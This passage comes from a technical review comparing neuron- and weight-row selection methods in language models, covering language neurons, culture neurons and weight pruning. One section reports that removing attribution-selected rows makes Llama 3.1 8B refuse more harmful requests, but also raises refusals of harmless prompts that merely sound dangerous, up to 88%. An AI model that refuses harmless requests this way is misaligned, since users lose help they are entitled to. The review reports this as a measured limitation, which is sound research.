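| Gaussian classifier | not tested | 0.09 |
| Random | 81% | 0.02 |

The two classifier-based selections did best on the classifier test, as expected. The test separates good and bad selections poorly, because even 100 random coordinates reached 92%. Fan and colleagues therefore suggested judging a method by how well it agrees with the others. They report in their summary that methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this is true only of the closest pairs, such as the elastic net and the difference between averages (66%).

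Scoring methods by agreement has its own bias, because three of the six are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalty and can outvote a method that works differently. A method that found a completely different but equally useful set of neurons would get a low score. Fan and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### LAPE and distribution-aware selection

In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons. The distribution-aware method, which compares a neuron's whole range of activations in each language, selected 2,972 for single languages. The two lists share 989 neurons, far more than the roughly 30 expected by chance, but only 15% of the 6,570 neurons that appear in either list (a Jaccard overlap of 0.15).

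*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* separately tested the neurons that both selectors chose and the two sets that only one selector chose. The table shows the average rise in negative log-likelihood on Wikipedia text after mean replacement and the ratio of on-target to off-target damage.

| Model | Selected by | Neurons | On-target damage | Off-target damage | Ratio |
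|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | both | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | new method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | both | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 | 239 |
| SmolLM3 3B | new method only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 | 204 |
| SmolLM3 3B | LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 | 3 |

The neurons that only LAPE selected are the largest group in both models, but they cause the least on-target damage and the most off-target damage. The shared neurons have the highest ratios of on-target to off-target damage, although these ratios are imprecise because the off-target damage is near 0.001. Keeping only the neurons that both selectors choose seems a reasonable way to get a short list of neurons with specific effects. It would miss many others that matter, since the neurons that only the new method selected cause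 at least as much on-target damage as the shared ones.

In Llama, changing both groups of neurons together also caused more than twice the combined damage of changing each group separately. The damage was 0.265 for the shared neurons, 0.295 for those only the new method selected, and 1.20 for both together. Each group probably compensates in part when the other is disturbed, so testing one group alone would understate how much the model relies on it.

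Some of the disagreement comes from how the methods assign neurons to languages. The comparison leaves out the neurons that the distribution-aware method assigned to groups of languages, including most of its Chinese neurons. The methods may therefore agree more on which neurons distinguish languages than on which language each neuron belongs to.

This sorting affects how well the neurons can be used to change Llama's language. Switching from other languages into Chinese worked 65% of the time with LAPE's neurons, but only 14% with the new method's single-language neurons. Adding the multi-language neurons raised the new method's success rate to 76%. The two methods also silenced the original language in different ways, so these rates aren't strictly comparable.

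The new method's advantage varies with the model and the intervention. These are the average on-target damages over seven languages:

| Model | Mean replacement: LAPE | Mean replacement: new | Zero: LAPE | Zero: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.59 | 1.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.61 | 1.85 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

With mean replacement, the new method's neurons cause more than twice as much damage as LAPE's in Llama and SmolLM3, but only 14% more in Qwen3. Zeroing the neurons causes about the same damage for both selectors in all three models, although the new method always uses fewer neurons.

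### Low overlap between lists of different lengths

Jaccard overlap can be low simply because one list is longer than the other. Lists of 4,587 and 2,972 neurons can't have an overlap above 0.65, even if the longer list contains every neuron in the shorter one.

In the distribution-aware study, replacing the overlap coefficient with Wasserstein distance produced a list of 5,603 neurons, whose Jaccard overlap with the original list was only 0.47. Given the lengths of the two lists, the new, longer one must contain about 92% of the original neurons, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the difference in length.

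However, the two measures rank neurons differently. When the researchers cut the longer list to its top 2,972 neurons, the on-target damage fell from 0.96 to 0.62, compared with 1.20 for the original list. A fair comparison therefore needs lists of equal length, preferably at several lengths. Kargaran and colleagues equalised their lists for programming languages for the same reason.

### Five selectors for culture neurons

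In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) compared five selectors on three models that process images and text. They used CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs from many countries, and grouped the questions into 25 cultures. All questions were in English so that neurons for a language wouldn't be mistaken for neurons for a culture. They selected neurons using half the questions and tested them on the other half.

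One selector chose neurons at random, and the other four used firing rates. For a culture c, with p_c as the neuron's firing rate on questions about that culture, the scores are:

firing rate = p_c

LAPE = entropy of the scaled rates across all cultures

mean difference = | p_c − average rate over all cultures |

margin = p_c − second-highest rate, if c has the highest rate

Zhao and colleagues introduced the margin score, which they call Contrastive Activation Margin (ConAct). It assigns each neuron only to the culture with the highest rate. The invented neurons below show how much the scores can differ for Egypt.

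| Neuron | Egypt | India | Japan | Norway | LAPE | Mean difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.30 | none |

Each score ranks a different neuron first because each measures a different property. Firing rate selects neuron 1, which doesn't distinguish the cultures at all. LAPE selects neuron 2, which also fires on India. The mean difference selects neuron 4, which fires less on Egypt than on anything else, and the margin selects neuron 3.

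For each culture, Zhao and colleagues set the gate activations of the top 1% of neurons to zero. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about that culture and about other cultures.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-VL: own | Qwen2.5-VL: others | Pangea: own | Pangea: others | LLaVA: own | LLaVA: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.2 | | 1.0* | | −0.5 | |
| Firing rate | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
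| LAPE | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Mean difference | −4.6 | −1.3 | −4.2 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| ConAct | −5.5 | −0.6 | −4.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

*\*The paper gives this value without a sign. The random neurons are the same for every culture.*

ConAct separates cultures best in Qwen and Pangea. It outperforms the mean difference mostly because it does less damage to other cultures. On the neurons' own culture, the two differ by only 0.9 points in Qwen and 0.1 in Pangea, which could be due to chance.

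LAPE shows almost no separation in any of the models. In Qwen, disabling its neurons changed 4.6% of the answers, about as many as disabling random neurons did. But this is weak evidence against LAPE itself, because Zhao and colleagues changed its last step. They chose the low-entropy neurons with the highest firing rate for each culture, without comparing that rate to the rates for other cultures, so the 25 lists probably share most of their neurons.

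Selecting neurons by entropy is also harder for culture than for language. The average neuron's firing rate had a standard deviation across cultures of only 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Unless a neuron's overall firing rate is very low, variation this small leaves its entropy close to the maximum.

### Doubts about the culture neurons

The 1% cut is loose for ConAct. ConAct assigns each neuron to one culture, so 25 lists of 1% would together include a quarter of the model's neurons, and many of those probably have tiny margins. The samples were also small because the researchers recorded activations only on questions the model answered correctly. In Pangea, that left 22 questions about Japan, few enough for a culture to have the highest rate by chance. The damage on new questions shows that the lists contain some neurons with real effects, but not that most of the listed neurons have them.

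LLaVA differs from Qwen and Pangea. In LLaVA, the neurons LAPE selected did the most damage, equally for all cultures, while those selected by ConAct and the mean difference had small effects. Zhao and colleagues had expected ConAct to be more useful in models whose neurons vary a lot between cultures. They report that the standard deviation of the firing rate exceeds its mean for 12.3% of neurons in Qwen and 9.6% in Pangea, but only 0.03% in LLaVA.

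But almost silent neurons easily meet that condition. If a neuron fires for only one of 25 cultures, the standard deviation of its firing rate across cultures is about five times the average, however rarely it fires. In absolute terms, firing rates varied slightly more in LLaVA than in the other models, so the explanation is doubtful. The agreement between Qwen and Pangea is also less impressive because Pangea's language model is a direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL.

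The choice of selector also changes which layers the neurons are found in. In LLaVA, firing rate and LAPE mostly selected neurons in the earliest and latest layers. The mean difference selected them mainly in layers 15 to 24, and ConAct selected relatively more in the first seven layers. In Qwen, the mean difference selected few neurons in layers 15 to 18, while ConAct's neurons were spread more evenly over the middle and late layers. A claim that a model handles culture in particular layers therefore needs support from more than one selector.

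The choice of cultures to compare also matters. When Zhao and colleagues treated six Indian language groups as separate cultures, disabling a group's own ConAct neurons changed accuracy by between −3 and +4 points. With 100 to 143 test questions per group, most of these changes amount to only a few answers. A neuron that responds to India in general would have almost no margin here, because another Indian group would activate it almost as strongly.

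### Seven selectors for weight rows

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors by removing the weight-matrix rows that each one ranked least or most important. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.38 million rows, including those in its attention layers. In a gated layer, each neuron has one row in the gate and one in the second branch, and setting either to zero disables the neuron. Other rows, such as those that produce a layer's output, don't correspond to neurons.

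The first test concerned general importance for predicting text, not a particular concept. It compared random choice with six other selectors:

- **Magnitude:** the average size of a row's weights.
- **Wanda:** the size of the weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs.
- **Mean activation:** the average size of the row's output.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** and **integrated gradients:** the two attribution methods, applied here to rows.
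- **Consensus:** the average of the two attribution rankings.

All the selectors except random choice and magnitude used up to 128 short Wikipedia texts. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose perplexity was 10.6 before any rows were removed. The stability column gives the rank correlation between scores from 8 texts and scores from 128.

| Selector | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
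|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 |

Removing the rows that a good selector ranks lowest should do little harm. Mean activation gave almost the same ranking with 8 texts as with 128, but removing its lowest-ranked rows raised Llama 3.1's perplexity to 139,874, slightly worse than choosing every token at random from its vocabulary of about 128,000. Eight texts are enough to measure average activation reliably, but a row with small outputs can still be essential.

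Eswar and colleagues summarise each selector by the difference between the two perplexities. This difference is hard to interpret, because once the model has collapsed it hardly matters whether its perplexity is one million or eight million. LRP scores best by this measure, although removing its lowest-ranked rows did much more harm than removing the lowest-ranked rows from integrated gradients.

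LRP's weakness is clearer on ordinary tasks. Removing the lowest 10% of rows reduced average accuracy on eight tasks from 67% to 58% for both integrated gradients and the consensus. For LRP, accuracy fell to 33%, close to the 31% from removing random rows.

Much of the advantage of the attribution methods came from choosing the right layers. When Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, keeping the number removed from each layer the same as for LRP, perplexity was 459, lower than when they removed the rows LRP chose. The same control for integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 98 for the rows the method selected, so integrated gradients did identify dispensable rows within layers.

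The best selector also depends on the cutoff and the model. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation didn't change perplexity, while removing 10% with any attribution method nearly doubled it or worse. At 20%, mean activation failed completely, but the attribution methods didn't. One possible reason is that Gemma 3 also processes images, so the rows with no activity on text may belong to its image encoder.

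### Different rows that produce the same refusals

The second test was about one specific behaviour, refusal. Eswar and colleagues paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones and measured whether a model was more likely to begin its answer with a refusal or with agreement. They used attribution to find rows that promoted agreement more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, excluded rows important for ordinary text, and set the top remaining rows to zero. If the selection was right, the model should refuse more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

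In Llama 3.1 8B, the attribution methods raised refusals of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of harmless prompts. Mean activation lowered refusals of hateful requests from 49% to 12%. To check whether the individual rows mattered, the researchers compared LRP's selection with random rows from the same layers, averaged over three random draws.

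| Type of request | Rows set to zero | Refusals: LRP rows | Refusals: random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The gaps are large enough to show that choosing the right layers isn't enough here. The control is imperfect because its random rows could include rows the model needs for ordinary text, which LRP's selection avoided. This limitation matters most for the medical and legal requests, where removing 10% of rows ruined the model's general abilities even with LRP.

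The selected rows weren't specific to harmful requests either. On a harder set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For hate and crime, accuracy on maths problems also fell by 22 to 34 percentage points.

LRP and integrated gradients both produced refusals, but the Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was only 0.03 to 0.06, meaning the two lists shared about 6% to 11% of their rows. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows can cause refusal, and they say they aren't claiming that any one set is necessary or unique.

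The selectors' lists may overlap more when counted by neuron than by row. If LRP selects a neuron's gate row and integrated gradients selects the row for its second branch, the lists share no row, but both edits disable the same neuron. About 78% of LRP's top rows in Llama 3.1 8B were gate rows or second-branch rows. Counting neurons instead of rows, and then testing the shared neurons alone, would show how much real redundancy there is.

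### Finding out why two lists differ

To check whether selectors disagree because of sampling noise, a researcher can split the texts in half and run each selector on both halves. If LAPE's two lists overlap by 0.8 with each other but only by 0.15 with another selector's list, noise can't be the main cause of the disagreement. A selector can still pick the wrong neurons when its two lists overlap heavily, as mean activation does.

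Scoring the same neurons with both selectors shows whether they measure different properties. LAPE, for example, can't identify the English neurons with negative activations, however much text it uses. In the audit of weight rows, the activation- and weight-based rankings of Llama's rows correlated negatively with the attribution rankings (between −0.30 and −0.58), and no amount of data would make those rankings converge.

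If two non-overlapping lists of neurons are redundant, disabling either one should have a similar effect on the same behaviour. Similar effects alone don't establish redundancy, since two lists can lower the same score for different reasons. Disabling both together shows whether each was compensating for the other, as the unequal sums in Llama suggest.

Comparing selectors by their full rankings, or by lists of equal length, removes differences caused by how many neurons each one keeps. If the lists match near the top and diverge further down, the selectors probably differ only on marginal neurons.

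### Tests that favour a particular selector

Each common test resembles the score of some selector, which gives that selector an advantage. Selectors that use classifier weights do better on a classifier test, and distribution-aware selectors do better when the test replaces activations with their mean than when it sets them to zero.

Similarly, ConAct favors neurons that respond to one culture more than to any other, and Zhao and colleagues judged selectors by how much more they harmed results for one culture than for the others. In the audit of weight rows, the attribution methods used text from the same source as the first test and estimated each row's contribution to the same kind of prediction that the test measured. In Le and Li's comparison of CRANE with LAPE, the winning selector chose neurons by their contributions to the output, and the test measured changes in the output.

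This resemblance is sometimes reasonable, since a score based on predictions is a sensible way to find neurons that affect predictions. But researchers then can't tell from the comparison whether the idea behind a selector is better or the other selectors lacked the relevant information. In the refusal test, the attribution methods compared harmful with harmless prompts, while mean activation did not. A fairer test would have included a selector based on the difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt.

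Antverg and Belinkov showed that the effect of a fixed selection can depend heavily on the intervention. For Spanish gender in an early layer, setting the top 50 coordinates to zero caused errors in 1% of the model's predictions, while shifting them towards the other gender caused errors in 49%. Testing only with zeroing would have made the selection look useless.

Testing every selector with every intervention reduces this problem, and so does adding tasks that none of the scores use. Eswar and colleagues chose rows by the opening words of refusals, and those words may also influence their automatic judge. They therefore tested the edited models on a separate set of harmful requests in 45 categories. With the attribution methods' edits for hate and crime, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76% to 98% of these requests.
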